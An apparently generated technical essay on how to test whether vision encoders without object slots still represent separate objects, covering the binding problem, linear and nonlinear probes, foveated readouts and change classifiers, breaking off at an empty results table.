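# Testing whether a neural network without object slots still represents separate objects

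## Slots, distributed codes and what it means to find one in the other

An image encoder is a neural network that turns the pixels of an image into a list of numbers, the latent code. The rest of the system uses only this code to do its task, such as naming the objects or predicting the next frame of a video. When an image shows several objects, object-centric models keep a separate vector for each one, called a slot, which should hold everything the model encodes about that object. Ordinary networks instead learn a distributed representation, in which the same units carry information about several objects at once.

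The layout of a distributed code isn't enough to show what the code contains. A network could spread two objects over all of its units so regularly that a short calculation would separate them. Researchers test for this with a frozen encoder, a trained network whose weights are held fixed while another model is trained on its outputs. The other model is usually a probe, a small model that predicts a chosen label, such as the colour of the leftmost object, from the frozen features. If the probe succeeds, either the code already represented the objects in a form that was easy to read out or the probe learned to separate them itself, and much of the method consists of distinguishing these two cases.

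An encoder can output a pooled vector, which is one vector for the whole image, or patch features, the grid of vectors (one per image patch) that a vision transformer produces. A slot in the strict sense represents a whole object, such as a dog, in one vector. Patch features instead divide the scene by location, so a large dog covers dozens of patches, and a patch on its outline contains part of the dog and part of the sofa. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) uses the term more broadly and classes a grid of location vectors as "spatial slots".

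### How Slot Attention makes slots

Many slot models use a module called Slot Attention, which Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*. It takes N feature vectors from an encoder, one per image location, and returns K slots. The slots start as random draws from a single learned Gaussian distribution, so at first they differ only by noise. The module then repeats a short loop, three times in the published experiments. In each pass, it computes a dot product between every feature vector and every slot, and a softmax turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one.

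The softmax runs across the slots, so they compete for each image location. If one slot gets 0.9 of the attention at a location, the others split the remaining 0.1. The module then averages the image features for each slot, weighted by that slot's share of each location, and a small recurrent network uses the average to update the slot. After a few rounds, different slots tend to settle on different objects. The same network weights process every slot, so the slots share one format and any slot can end up with any object. In the unsupervised version, a decoder renders each slot separately and blends the renderings into one image, and the reconstruction error trains the whole system.

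Dividing a code into K vectors is not enough to separate the objects in a scene. Locatello and colleagues replaced Slot Attention with a plain multilayer perceptron that mapped the encoder's features to K vectors. On CLEVR6, a set of rendered scenes with at most six simple solids, Slot Attention scored 98.8 for how well its segmentation matched the true objects (100 is perfect, 0 is chance), and the perceptron scored 60.4. On a dataset of Tetris-like shapes, the scores were 99.5 and 25.1. Conversely, a slot-free encoder may represent objects separately even though nothing in the form of its code shows it.

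### The binding problem

Suppose an encoder has four units, for red, blue, square and circle, each set to 1 if its feature appears anywhere in the image. An image of a red square and a blue circle gets the code (1, 1, 1, 1), and so does an image of a blue square and a red circle. The code is right about which features are present but doesn't record which colour goes with which shape, so the two images are indistinguishable. Greff and colleagues illustrate this "superposition catastrophe" with a red apple and a green pear, and treat it as one aspect of a wider binding problem, the difficulty neural networks have in flexibly combining information that is spread across their units. For testing, binding can be defined more narrowly as information about which features, or which patches, belong to the same object.

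Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, quantify what the four-unit code lacks. They describe a scene by its feature code F, which lists the features present, and its object code O, which lists the objects present, where an object is a conjunction such as "red square". With the possible objects in the order red square, red circle, blue square, blue circle, the original scene has object code (1, 0, 0, 1) and the swapped one has (0, 1, 1, 0). Both scenes have the same F, so if they are equally likely, F leaves exactly one bit of uncertainty about O. The binding information in a representation Z is the mutual information I(O; Z), and the conditional version, I(O; Z | F), measures only the information about O that Z adds to F.

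Slots supply the missing bit by keeping red and square in one vector and blue and circle in another. A single extra unit that switches on when a red square is present would also supply it for these two scenes, and the definition doesn't distinguish between the two solutions.

### Two toy codes

Suppose two objects sit on a line at positions a and b. A slotted code stores (a, b). A distributed code stores (a + b, a − b). With a = 3 and b = 1, the slotted code is (3, 1) and the distributed one is (4, 2). Neither number in the distributed code belongs to either object. Yet

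a = ½ [(a + b) + (a − b)]

b = ½ [(a + b) − (a − b)]

so half the sum of the two stored numbers gives back the position of one object, and half their difference gives back the other: 3 and 1. As a matrix, the map has rows (½, ½) and (½, −½). It is linear and it is the same for every scene. The objects were separate in the code all along, only along the diagonals of the space instead of its axes.

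The distributed toy code is a special case of a tensor product representation, which, as Greff and colleagues describe it, multiplies each object's vector by a "role" vector and adds up the results. In the toy code, one object has the role (1, 1) and the other has the role (1, −1). If the roles are (1, 0) and (0, 1) instead, the representation is a set of slots. As long as the roles are linearly independent, a matrix multiplication recovers every object. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) gives an example in which a unit-by-unit analysis finds no match between a network and the variables it computes, and concludes that "there is an alignment, but not in the basis we chose".

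Moving the object at a one step to the right changes the toy code by (+1, +1), while moving the object at b one step to the right changes it by (+1, −1). The two changes have the same magnitudes and differ only in the sign of the second component.

Some mixtures of two objects' positions, a and b, cannot be fully reversed. If the code stores only a + b, the separate positions cannot be recovered. If it also stores the absolute value of a − b, one can work out that the objects are at positions 3 and 1, for example, but not which object is at which position. This is a small instance of the binding problem.

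### Four claims

"The model represents objects" can mean at least four things, each stronger than the one before.

The presence claim is that the information is somewhere in the code. Mutual information measures this, regardless of how hard the information is to extract. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) give the example of intercepted encrypted messages, which are highly informative about the opponent's plans in Shannon's sense but useless without the key. The presence claim is also easy to satisfy. By the data processing inequality, no computation on an image can add information about its objects, so the raw pixels score at least as high as any encoder. Even an untrained network preserves much of this information. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method in language models, cites several studies in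 which probes decoded significant information from random features. This is the reason to compare a trained encoder with a random one, which has the same architecture but untrained weights.

The readout claim is that a simple function can extract the information. Suppose the positions a and b are whole numbers from 0 to 9 and the code stores the single number 10a + b, which is 31 in the running example. This number determines both positions exactly, but if the positions are independent and uniform, the best linear predictor explains about 99% of the variance in a and about 1% of the variance in b. Xu and colleagues define usable information, relative to a family V of permitted predictors, as the drop in the best achievable prediction loss when a predictor from V can see the code. With linear predictors and squared error, this amounts to the variance explained. *Bridging Functional and Representational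 Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the same point for learned representations, where a highly nonlinear encoding can have high total information but low usable information. A claim that the objects are decodable is therefore incomplete unless it names the class of decoder.

Slots share a format, so one small probe can run on each slot in turn and return that object's properties. Dittadi, Papa and colleagues (2022), in *Generalization and Robustness Implications in Object-Centric Learning*, note that a distributed code has no per-object piece to give such a probe. Their probe therefore outputs the properties of all the objects together, and they then match predictions to objects, using either an order fixed in advance or the assignment with the lowest total error. Two narrower tests avoid this matching. A change classifier is a linear classifier that uses the absolute difference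 between two images' codes to predict which object changed. A same-object probe predicts whether two patches belong to one object.

The subspace claim is that each object has its own part of the code, perhaps after a change of basis. *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations* (Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) gives an exact version. Each true object k has a vector z_k of properties. A model "slot-identifies" the scene if every z_k corresponds to exactly one inferred slot, and that slot equals h_k(z_k) for some smooth, invertible function h_k. The slots may be in a different order, and each may describe its object in its own coordinates, but no slot may depend on two objects.

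Easy readout doesn't guarantee this. The code (a, b, ab) gives up both positions to a trivial linear probe, yet no linear change of basis gets rid of a component that depends on both objects. Saanum, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2024), in *Next State Prediction Gives Rise to Entangled, Yet Compositional Representations of Objects*, make a related point about their change classifier. If one object always moves the first latent a little and the second a lot, and another object does the reverse, the classifier can name the object that changed although both latents serve both objects. (A change of basis might undo that overlap, as it does in the toy code. The classifier's accuracy just doesn't establish it.)

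Distributed alignment search is one way to test the claim in trained networks. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes it as learning an invertible function from the hidden state to a vector of the same size, then testing whether that vector splits into orthogonal subspaces, one per variable, plus a leftover subspace for activity with no effect on behaviour. The flexibility of the function matters a great deal, because with no limit on it the subspace claim is equivalent to the presence claim. If a code determines every object and contains nothing else, some invertible function from the code to separate objects always exists, such as the one that splits 31 into its digits.

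The use claim is that the model's later computation relies on the structure. Suppose the layers after the toy code compute only the midpoint of the two objects, and so read only a + b. The two positions are linearly readable and separable, but their separation doesn't affect the output. Probes can't detect this. Belinkov calls the disconnect between the probe and the original model a main limitation of probing, and Huang and colleagues concede that their measure may pick up information that the model's own readout cannot access. Testing for use requires an intervention, which means changing the part of the code that supposedly belongs to one object and checking whether the model's output changes for that object and no other.

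In the table, each toy code satisfies every claim in the rows above its own.

| Claim | Toy code that falls short | Tests that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | a + b | Flexible probes, compared with a random encoder; slot decoder |
| Readout | 10a + b | Change classifier; same-object probe |
| Subspace | (a, b, ab) | Tests of geometry; slot decoder with a simple slot head |
| Use | (a + b, a − b), if later layers read only a + b | Interventions |

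The slot decoder appears twice because what its results show depends on its parts. The decoder rebuilds an image from K slot vectors, rendering each slot separately. On a frozen encoder it also needs a slot head, which is trained to map the frozen code to those K vectors. Saanum and colleagues trained a slot decoder on a contrastive world model (CWM), a slot-free model that learns to predict the code of the next video frame and distinguish it from the codes of other frames. The decoder rebuilt scenes of coloured cubes one cube at a time. However, a powerful slot head could do much of the separating itself, and the result would then support little more than the claim that information about the objects is present in the code.

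### Why the answer matters

A readout is enough to monitor an object in a model, but editing that object without changing the others requires knowing its subspace. In the toy code, raising only the first number by 1 moves both objects half a step. Someone who knows the right basis can instead add (1, 1), which moves one object a full step and leaves the other in place.

Model designers need to know whether they have to build in slots. Saanum and colleagues found that some slot-free models matched slotted ones at predicting object motion, and Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* that pretraining alone can teach a transformer which patches belong to the same object. Two 2026 papers appear to contradict each other on whether slots help with downstream tasks.

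In *Lost in the Slots*, Dey, Sahdev and colleagues (2026) connected slot models and ordinary patch features to pretrained language models and compared them on questions about images. Patch features did better in almost every comparison. With a 7-billion-parameter language model, on a task that involves locating the object a phrase describes, patch features from the DINOv2 encoder scored 69.5 and the best slot model scored 41.4. Raising the number of slots in one model from 7 to 144 did not close the gap. When they kept that model's grouping at 7 slots but replaced each slot vector with the average of the patch features in its region, accuracy at naming the object's category rose from 49% to 61%. Since the grouping was the same, this suggests that the slot vectors had lost some of the information in the patch features. For another slot model, however, the same replacement made almost no difference.

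In *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) trained small question-answering networks on synthetic scenes and tested them on combinations of shape, size and material that never occurred in training. On the medium-difficulty version of one dataset, a two-layer network scored 12.3 percentage points higher with 7 slots than with 256 patch vectors. With five layers the advantage fell to 3 points, and on the easiest version the patch vectors scored 2.9 points higher than the slots.

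These results conflict less than the titles suggest. Both papers compute slots from the features of a pretrained encoder, so the slots cannot contain more about the scene than those features do. Any advantage of slots must therefore come from easier readout. This should matter most when the network reading them is small or has seen little data, which is where Kapl and colleagues find the advantage. Dey and colleagues use much larger readers, which benefit less from easier readout and are hurt more by lost detail. If a frozen distributed code satisfies the subspace claim under a simple map, an engineer could apply that map afterwards to get the convenience of slots without losing detail. If the code satisfies only the presence claim, the case for building slots in is much stronger, at least for small models.

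## Choosing the test scenes and which encoder outputs to read

Before training a probe, an experimenter has to choose the test scenes and which of the encoder's outputs to read. A probe can succeed on poorly chosen scenes even when the code doesn't separate objects, and it can miss a separation that exists if it reads the wrong output.

### Scenes that close off shortcuts

The simplest test scenes contain the same objects every time. Saanum and colleagues generated 14,000 videos of the same five cubes interacting, varying only their starting positions and velocities. Using the same objects makes labelling easy, because "the red cube" means the same thing in every scene and a probe can have one output per object. But a network trained on such videos could devote some units to the red cube and others to the blue one, leaving no units for a green cylinder. Varying the objects rules out this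 kind of code. Saanum and colleagues also used MOVi-A, a set of simulated videos in which the number of objects, their shapes and their physical properties all vary. In these videos "object 3" has no fixed meaning, so the experimenter needs another way to match predictions to objects.

Objects should also share features. If every object in the dataset has its own colour, a probe can find each one by colour alone, without any information about which colour goes with which shape. Placing a red square next to a red circle and a blue square removes this shortcut. In the extreme case, the objects look identical. Greff and colleagues give the example of a ball hidden under one of three identical cups, where a viewer has to keep track of each cup separately. A test based on colour and shape can't count the cups as three objects unless it also uses location.

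A probe can also guess an object from its context. *Interpreting the structure of multi-object representations in vision encoders* (Khajuria, Dias and colleagues, 2024) probes pairs of objects in COCO, a large set of everyday photographs. One set of images pairs a cat or dog with a bench, chair, couch or bed. The paper balances how often each combination occurs, because otherwise a probe could detect the cat and guess the couch. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) reports a similar problem with position. In an existing set of rendered animals, certain attributes were associated with the left side of the image and others with the right, so the paper introduces a new version with the attributes randomised across positions.

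Occlusion makes it harder for an encoder to pass the test by treating each connected patch of colour as an object. Huang and colleagues rendered scenes of simple solids from five camera heights, since a lower camera makes the objects overlap more. From the highest camera to the lowest, the share of binding information beyond the list of features that they could decode from DINOv2 fell from 58.7% to 45.0%. Some of this fall may not be due to the encoder, because a lower camera also removes evidence from the image. Completely hidden objects should be left out of the labels.

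A probe trained on many red cubes can learn "red cube" as a single pattern, and testing it on combinations left out of training rules out success by such memorisation. Koishigarina and colleagues put each pairing of an attribute and an object in only one of the training, validation and test sets, so a probe tested on red cubes was trained on red only in other shapes. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, proved that two combinations per colour or shape are enough for perfect generalisation if the representation is linearly factored, meaning that an object's code is the sum of one vector for its colour and one for its shape. The code for an unseen red circle then equals the code for a red square, minus that for a blue square, plus that for a blue circle.

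Failure on held-out combinations is harder to interpret, because the probe may be the cause. In *Support×Operation Factorization*, Wang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) edited one region of a COCO photograph (a person, a vehicle or the background) by shifting its hue, inverting its colours or adding stripes, giving nine combinations of region and edit. They trained readouts on eight combinations and tested them on the ninth, using the change in the frozen patch features of DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. An ordinary two-layer probe was right 4.9% of the time, worse than guessing (11%), probably because it had learned that the ninth combination never occurs. A readout that scored the region and the type of edit separately, and was given each training combination's place in the region-by-edit grid, reached 79.9% on the same features. But it also reached 57.3% on a random encoder and 50.3% on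 raw pixels, so much of its success came from its own design.

### Pairs of scenes that differ in one object

When several objects move at once, it is hard to tell which of them caused a change in the encoder's output. Saanum and colleagues therefore tested their models on pairs of frames in which only one object changes, so the other objects' movements can't provide cues.

Editing one object doesn't rule out a code that stores only totals. Recolouring a red cube blue, for example, changes the number of red things in the scene, so a tally of colours would change too. A swap is a stricter test, because if a red square and a blue circle exchange colours, every total stays the same. Edits to one object are therefore better for testing whether objects have separate parts of the code, and swaps are better for testing binding.

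The way an edit is made also matters. Wang and colleagues repeated their test on scenes from a physics simulator, where they pasted stripes onto the finished image but changed hues by altering the material and rendering the scene again. With DINOv3, their readout scored at least 99% on the held-out stripe combinations and between 9% and 28% on the held-out hue combinations. They suggest that re-rendered changes show up more weakly in the patch features, although stripes and hues differ in other ways too. The scenes also have to be complex enough that a readout from raw pixels fails the same test.

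### Measuring binding information

Huang and colleagues' measure of binding information shows how much the choice of output matters. It equals the entropy H(O), which is the uncertainty about the object code in bits before anyone looks at the representation Z, minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards:

I(O; Z) = H(O) − H(O | Z)

The feature-conditioned form subtracts what Z reveals about the feature code F:

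I(O; Z | F) = H(O | F) − H(O | Z, F) = I(O; Z) − I(F; Z)

The last step works because the objects determine the features. If you know that a scene contains a red square, you also know that it contains something red.

For synthetic scenes, H(O) can be calculated from the procedure that generated them. Estimating H(O | Z) requires a probe that predicts the object code from Z. The probe's average loss, in bits, equals H(O | Z) plus the extra loss due to the probe's imperfection. Subtracting the average loss from H(O) therefore gives a lower bound on the binding information, and a better probe can only raise this bound. The feature-conditioned estimate is not guaranteed to be a lower bound, because it also subtracts an estimate of I(F; Z). A poor feature probe underestimates I(F; Z), which makes the result too high.

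The ColorShape dataset has 8 colours and 8 shapes, giving 64 possible objects. Each image uses 6 colours and 6 shapes picked at random. It shows 18 of their 36 possible combinations, without overlap, and includes every chosen colour and shape at least once. The test set contains 131 different choices of colours and shapes, so the entropy of the features, H(F), is log₂ 131, or 7.0 bits. Each choice allows about 8 billion sets of 18 objects, which adds 32.9 bits, so the entropy of the object sets, H(O), is 39.9 bits. Knowing which colours and shapes are in a scene therefore gives less than a fifth of the information needed to identify its objects.

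They then read two outputs of the same frozen encoder, DINOv2-Large: the class token, which is a single vector that summarises the image, and the full set of patch features.

| Output | Probe | Binding information decoded | Beyond the features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class token | Linear | 5.7 bits (14.3%) | 0.3 bits (0.8%) |
| Class token | Quadratic | 17.9 bits (44.9%) | 12.5 bits (37.9%) |
| Class token | Four-layer network | 19.4 bits (48.5%) | 13.9 bits (42.4%) |
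| All patch features | Attention, then quadratic | 36.8 bits (92.2%) | 31.0 bits (94.1%) |

A linear probe on DINOv2's class token decoded 5.7 bits, all but 0.3 of them about which colours and shapes are present. A quadratic probe, which can multiply entries of the vector together, decoded about three times as much in total, so using only a linear probe can make DINOv2 seem to represent a scene as just a list of features. When Huang and colleagues simplified the quadratic probe so that the score for "red square" was the product of a colour readout shared by all red objects and a shape readout shared by all squares, it lost only 2.4 bits.

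Each probe predicted one object and received the correct answers for the objects earlier in the list, which is a valid way to add up the entropy of a long code. Without those answers, the quadratic probe's loss rose from 22.0 to 27.3 bits, and its binding information fell from 17.9 to 12.6 bits.

The 92.2% is strong evidence that the encoder preserves conjunctions of features at each place in the image, but not that it gathers a large object into one component. The attention probe takes a weighted average of the patch features, with weights it learns for each object, and its highest weight almost always fell on a patch of that object. Since the objects don't overlap, a patch on the red square has only one colour and one shape to encode, so the colour and shape are linked mostly by their shared location. Testing whether distant patches of the same object carry a common mark requires probes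 on pairs of patches.

A linear probe on a single vector can sometimes succeed. Koishigarina and colleagues tested CLIP, an encoder that learned to match images with captions. In scenes with two simple solids, linear probes on CLIP's image vector named the colour of a given object correctly 96% of the time, on combinations the probes hadn't seen. A fairer baseline is 50%, rather than the 12% expected from guessing among the eight possible colours, because a code that only lists two different colours narrows the choice to two. The researchers also trained an encoder to register only which attributes were present, and probes on that encoder reached 66%, well below CLIP's 96%.

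However, accuracy on CLIP's image vector fell to about 60% as the number of objects increased. Huang and colleagues used a different encoder and 18 objects per scene. The number of objects probably explains much of the difference between the two results, because a vector that binds two objects in a linearly readable way may fail to do so for 18.

### The foveated probe

In *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models*, Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan (2026) designed an experiment to distinguish information that an encoder lacks from information lost in pooling. They froze SigLIP, another encoder trained on images and captions, and changed only how they read its 729 patch features.

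Each scene has one small target among 10 to 50 other objects. The target is a circle or a triangle in red, yellow or purple, and the probe has to classify it as one of these six combinations. Some of the other objects are lures that share the target's shape or colour, but none of them is one of the six combinations. To edit the target, Michalkiewicz and colleagues swapped its colour, its shape or both with those of another object in the scene. This changes the correct answer but keeps the positions and the totals of each colour and shape the same. They scored a pair as correct only if the probe was right both before and after the swap. Guessing independently on each scene would get 1 in 36 pairs correct, or 2.8%.

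They compared four readouts: the encoder's own summary vector, the plain average of all patches, a "foveated" readout (named after the fovea, the eye's centre of sharp vision) and an oracle. The foveated readout learns a single query vector, scores every patch by its match with the query, and averages the patches weighted by those scores. It is trained only on the task labels, without the target's location. The oracle is given that location and averages only the patches that overlap the target. In each case, a small two-layer probe then classifies the resulting vector.

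When the target appeared alone, all four were at least 99.6% accurate. When other objects were present, accuracy on pairs was 3.2% for the summary vector, 3.5% for the plain average, 93.5% for the foveated readout and 99.3% for the oracle. The pattern was the same with CLIP and SigLIP 2 and with linear probes. In those versions, accuracy with the pooled vectors never exceeded 8.7%.

Ordinary accuracy would have made the plain average look much better. On single images, it was right 65.7% of the time with 10 to 19 other objects and 44.8% with 40 or more, against 16.7% for guessing. But a probe that goes by totals gives the same answer before and after a swap, so it can never get both right. The lures also suggest that the plain average goes by totals. Going from one to three lures with the target's shape raised its accuracy by 28.4 percentage points, and the same increase in lures with the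 other target shape lowered it by 24.9. The foveated readout's accuracy hardly changed.

### Why averaging hides a small object

Suppose that editing the target changes M of the N patch features and leaves the rest alone. Then

change in the average ≈ (M / N) × mean change in the affected patches

In these scenes the target is about 28 pixels wide and each patch covers 14 × 14 pixels, so the target can fit into as few as four patches. With M = 4 and N = 729, the average moves by 0.55% of the change in those patches. If an attention readout puts 60% of its weight on the same patches, its output moves by about 60% of that change, roughly 110 times as far.

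The formula leaves out an effect of the swaps. When the target turns from red to yellow, another object turns from yellow to red, and the two changes should largely cancel in a plain average. Michalkiewicz and colleagues' second task avoids this. All its objects are black, and the edit changes only the target, from a circle to a triangle or the reverse. The plain average scored 58.9% on pairs (chance is 25%), even though the target was half as wide. This is consistent with cancellation having been part of the problem, but the second task is also easier in other ways, since it has two possible answers instead of six and no deliberate lures. The foveated readout still did much better, at 93.7%.

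A probe can multiply a small signal by a large weight, so the signal's absolute size matters less than its size relative to everything else that varies. Michalkiewicz and colleagues measure this with a nuisance-to-signal ratio. The nuisance is the variance of the readout vector, averaged over coordinates, across scenes with the same target and different surroundings. The signal is the mean squared change in the vector when an edit changes the correct answer. The ratio for the plain average rose from 7.0 in the least crowded scenes to 15.4 in the most crowded, while the ratio for the foveated readout stayed near 0.3.

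They treat a ratio of 1 as the point where nuisance starts to outweigh signal, but the two quantities are on different scales. The squared difference between two random scenes is on average twice the variance, so a target edit and a random change of surroundings move the vector equally far at a ratio of 0.5. The ratio also combines all directions, whereas a probe can ignore those in which only the surroundings vary. A high ratio therefore shows that the signal is hard to find but doesn't prove that it is gone.

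### Weaker results on natural images

For photographs, Michalkiewicz and colleagues wrote pairs of questions about two objects of the same category in one image, such as the colour of the left animal and the colour of the right one. The two answers always differ, so no single colour for the whole image can be right for both. Every probe now receives the question, and the foveated readout computes its query from it.

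| Readout | Both answers right |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 1.0% |
| Question only | 2.3% |
| Summary vector | 3.8% |
| Plain average of patches | 4.3% |
| Foveated | 17.0% |
| Oracle | 33.0% |

The order is the same as in the synthetic scenes, but even the oracle gets only 33% of pairs right. Michalkiewicz and colleagues blame noisy boxes and colour labels, objects with several colours, and the need to get both answers right. It is also unclear what the oracle measures, because the main text describes it as averaging the patches inside the target's box, while the appendix describes its input as the target cut out of the photograph and enlarged to full size. If the appendix is right, the encoder has an easier task because it is given the object alone, and the 33% doesn't show what the patch features of the whole scene contain.

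Khajuria and colleagues found a smaller gap on COCO, and only for the less prominent objects. With BLIP, an encoder trained partly to caption images, linear probes identified the main object about equally well from the class token (91%) and from the average of the object's own patches (92%). For the less prominent object, accuracy was 66% from the class token and 81% from the patches. In a larger version of CLIP, probes did better with the class token than with the object's own patches.

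### Missing, or lost in pooling?

A probe on a pooled vector can fail for several reasons. The first check is whether it succeeds when the target appears alone. If it doesn't, the object may be too small or too unfamiliar for the encoder. If it does, comparing the other readouts on the same scenes distinguishes the remaining causes.

| Pooled vector | Learned attention over patches | Average over the target's patches | Interpretation |
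|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | Not needed | Not needed | The information survived pooling |
| Fails | Passes | Passes | The patches have it, and pooling lost it or made it too hard to read |
| Fails | Fails | Passes | The patches have it, but the readout didn't learn where to look |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | It may be missing, elsewhere in the image, or in a form the probe can't read |

The pooled vector should be tested with a nonlinear probe before it is counted as a failure, since using one on ColorShape raised the decoded share from 14.3% to 48.5%. The last row needs the most caution because a failed probe cannot prove that the information is absent. The information may be in other patches. In BLIP, a probe on the main object's patches identified the secondary object 59% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The information may also have been clearer earlier in the network. On the secondary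 object's own patches in BLIP, probe accuracy was 84% two layers before the end and 81% at the end.

Information lost in pooling matters if the rest of the system depends on the pooled output. Many models that answer questions about images pass all the patch features to a language model, so a poor class token is weak evidence of what they can do. The predictor in Saanum and colleagues' CWM, by contrast, gets only one vector per frame. It can't use anything the encoder leaves out of that vector, even if earlier layers represented every object separately.

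## Testing whether a linear classifier can tell which object changed

For a model like the CWM, which describes each frame with a single vector, the change classifier is a cheap way to check whether that vector keeps objects apart. If it does, moving the red cube should alter the vector differently from moving the blue one, and a simple classifier should be able to name the cube that moved. Saanum and colleagues run the test as follows:

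1. Collect pairs of frames that are identical except for one object, and label each pair with that object.
2. Pass both frames through the frozen encoder e to get two codes.
3. Take the absolute difference of the codes, unit by unit: |Δ| = |e(xₜ) − e(xₜ₊₁)|.
4. Train a linear classifier to predict the label from |Δ|, with an L1 penalty, which adds the absolute size of the classifier's weights to its loss.
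5. Measure accuracy on pairs the classifier hasn't seen. If K objects change equally often, guessing scores 1/K.

The L1 penalty pushes most of the weights to zero, so the classifier relies on a few units. This makes the classifier easier to interpret, but the test may underestimate how well the network represents separate objects if information about each object is spread across many units, so several penalty strengths are worth trying.

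### A mixed code that passes and one that fails

A code could store the positions a and b of two objects as (0.2a + 0.9b, 0.9a + 0.2b), so that both units respond to both objects. With a = 3 and b = 1, the code is (1.5, 2.9). Moving the first object one step to the right gives (1.7, 3.8), a change of (0.2, 0.9). Moving the second object instead gives (2.4, 3.1), a change of (0.9, 0.2). A classifier that picks the first object whenever the second unit changes more, and the second object otherwise, is always correct, whatever the size or direction of the step.

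The toy code (a + b, a − b) fails the same test. Moving one object by one step changes the code by (1, 1), and moving the other changes it by (1, −1). Taking absolute values makes both changes (1, 1), so the classifier cannot tell which object moved, even though a linear map can still recover both positions from the code.

Keeping the signs wouldn't help, because then even perfect slots would fail. In the slotted code (a, b), moving the first object right or left changes the code by (1, 0) or (−1, 0), and moving the second changes it by (0, 1) or (0, −1). No straight line separates the first two points from the last two. Taking absolute values merges left and right moves, so the slotted code passes, but the score then depends on the axes of the code. Rotating (a, b) by 45 degrees gives the toy code, apart from the scale and order of its two numbers. The rotation preserves all distances between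 codes, but accuracy drops from 100% to 50%.

Training may do nothing to prevent such a rotation. *DSReg* (2026) notes that if a scene's underlying variables follow a Gaussian distribution, a rotation can mix them without changing the distribution, so no training criterion that depends only on the distribution can detect it. Similarly, the CWM's loss depends only on distances between codes, so rotating every code and adjusting the predictor to match would leave the loss unchanged.

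With 50 units instead of two, two objects are very unlikely to produce exactly the same absolute changes. Partial overlap is more plausible, since a real object can move in two dimensions, turn and change size, and each kind of change produces its own pattern. One remedy is to keep the sign of each change and give the classifier the products of all pairs of changes. In the toy code, the product of the two changes is positive whenever the first object moves and negative whenever the second does. The drawback is that 50 units require 1,275 inputs.

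### Where the test comes from, and its known faults

This test is modelled on a metric that Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017) introduced in *β-VAE* to measure disentanglement, meaning that each factor of variation in an image, such as size or rotation, has its own unit. They pick one factor and draw pairs of images that share its value but differ at random in everything else. They average the absolute differences between the two images' representations over a batch of pairs, then train a linear classifier to identify the shared factor from that average. The unit for that factor should show the smallest difference.

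Saanum and colleagues reverse this design, since they change one object and hold the rest fixed. *Relevance Factor VAE* (2019) had already proposed a metric that varies a single factor, and reported that it agreed better with visual inspection than a metric that fixes one. The change classifier also gets one pair at a time, without the averaging. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) averages 64 pairs for each example, and *Beta-VAE Reproducibility* (2021) names the number of pairs as the setting on which the metric depends most. Scores from the two tests are therefore not comparable. (Saanum and colleagues credit the L1 penalty to Higgins and colleagues, whose appendix describes a plain softmax classifier and mentions no penalty.)

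Higgins and colleagues report that their own model scored 99.2% on images of a single flat shape, where guessing among four factors would score 25%. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the pixels vary most, scored 84.9%, so a fairly high score on simple scenes doesn't require a neural network. These figures use only the top half of each model's thirty scores, because Higgins and colleagues discarded the rest to remove failed training runs.

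One of the three objections to the metric in *Disentangling by Factorising* (Kim and Mnih, 2018) is that the score depends on how long the classifier trains. In the paper's experiments, the score kept rising with more iterations. Another is that a linear classifier can score well even when a factor is spread over a combination of units, which *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) also counts as a drawback. This second objection matters less for objects, which have several properties and need several units anyway.

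The most serious objection is that the metric can give 100% when the model has captured all the factors but one. Kim and Mnih show this with a model that encodes horizontal position, vertical position and scale, but not rotation. The classifier still gets a perfect score because it predicts rotation whenever the units for the other three factors all show a difference.

The change classifier has the same fault in reverse. Suppose the code stores only a. Moving the first object changes the code and moving the second doesn't, so a classifier that answers "the second" whenever the code stays the same is always right, even though the encoder has left that object out entirely. One safeguard is to add pairs in which only something irrelevant changes, such as a little pixel noise, and give them their own label. The classifier then can't use the absence of a change to identify the missing object.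 Kim and Mnih's replacement metric avoids the fault by finding the single unit that varies least when a factor is fixed, but representing a whole object takes more than one unit.

Differences in the size of the changes can also inflate the score. If the first object in the toy code always moved two steps and the second always moved one, the absolute changes would be (2, 2) and (1, 1), and the classifier could tell them apart by size alone. Rescaling every |Δ| to the same length removes this cue.

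### Saanum and colleagues' models

The slot-free models all have a convolutional encoder that outputs a code of 50 numbers, or 500 for the simulated MOVi videos. Two also have a dynamics module, which predicts the next frame's code from the current one. When a single frame doesn't determine what happens next, this module is a transformer that reads several past frames.

| Model | What it learns to do | Loss |
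|---|---|---|
| Auto-encoder | Rebuild the current frame | ‖xₜ − g(zₜ)‖² |
| Sequential auto-encoder | Predict the next code and rebuild the next frame from it | ‖xₜ₊₁ − g(z̃ₜ₊₁)‖² + ‖zₜ₊₁ − z̃ₜ₊₁‖² |
| Contrastive representation learner (CRL) | Match a frame with an altered copy of itself | ‖zₜ − e(h(xₜ))‖² + max(0, λ − ‖zₜ − e(h(x⁻))‖²) |
| CWM | Predict the next code | ‖zₜ₊₁ − z̃ₜ₊₁‖² + max(0, λ − ‖z⁻ − z̃ₜ₊₁‖²) |

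Here x is a frame, z its code, z̃ a predicted code, g the decoder and h a random alteration of the image. A minus sign marks a different frame from the same batch. The second term in each of the two contrastive losses stops the encoder from giving every frame the same code, which would make prediction trivial. With λ = 1, another frame's code at a squared distance of 0.3 from the prediction adds 0.7 to the loss, and one at a distance above 1 adds nothing.

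### Results on five datasets

| Dataset | Objects | Guessing | CWM |
|---|---|---|---|
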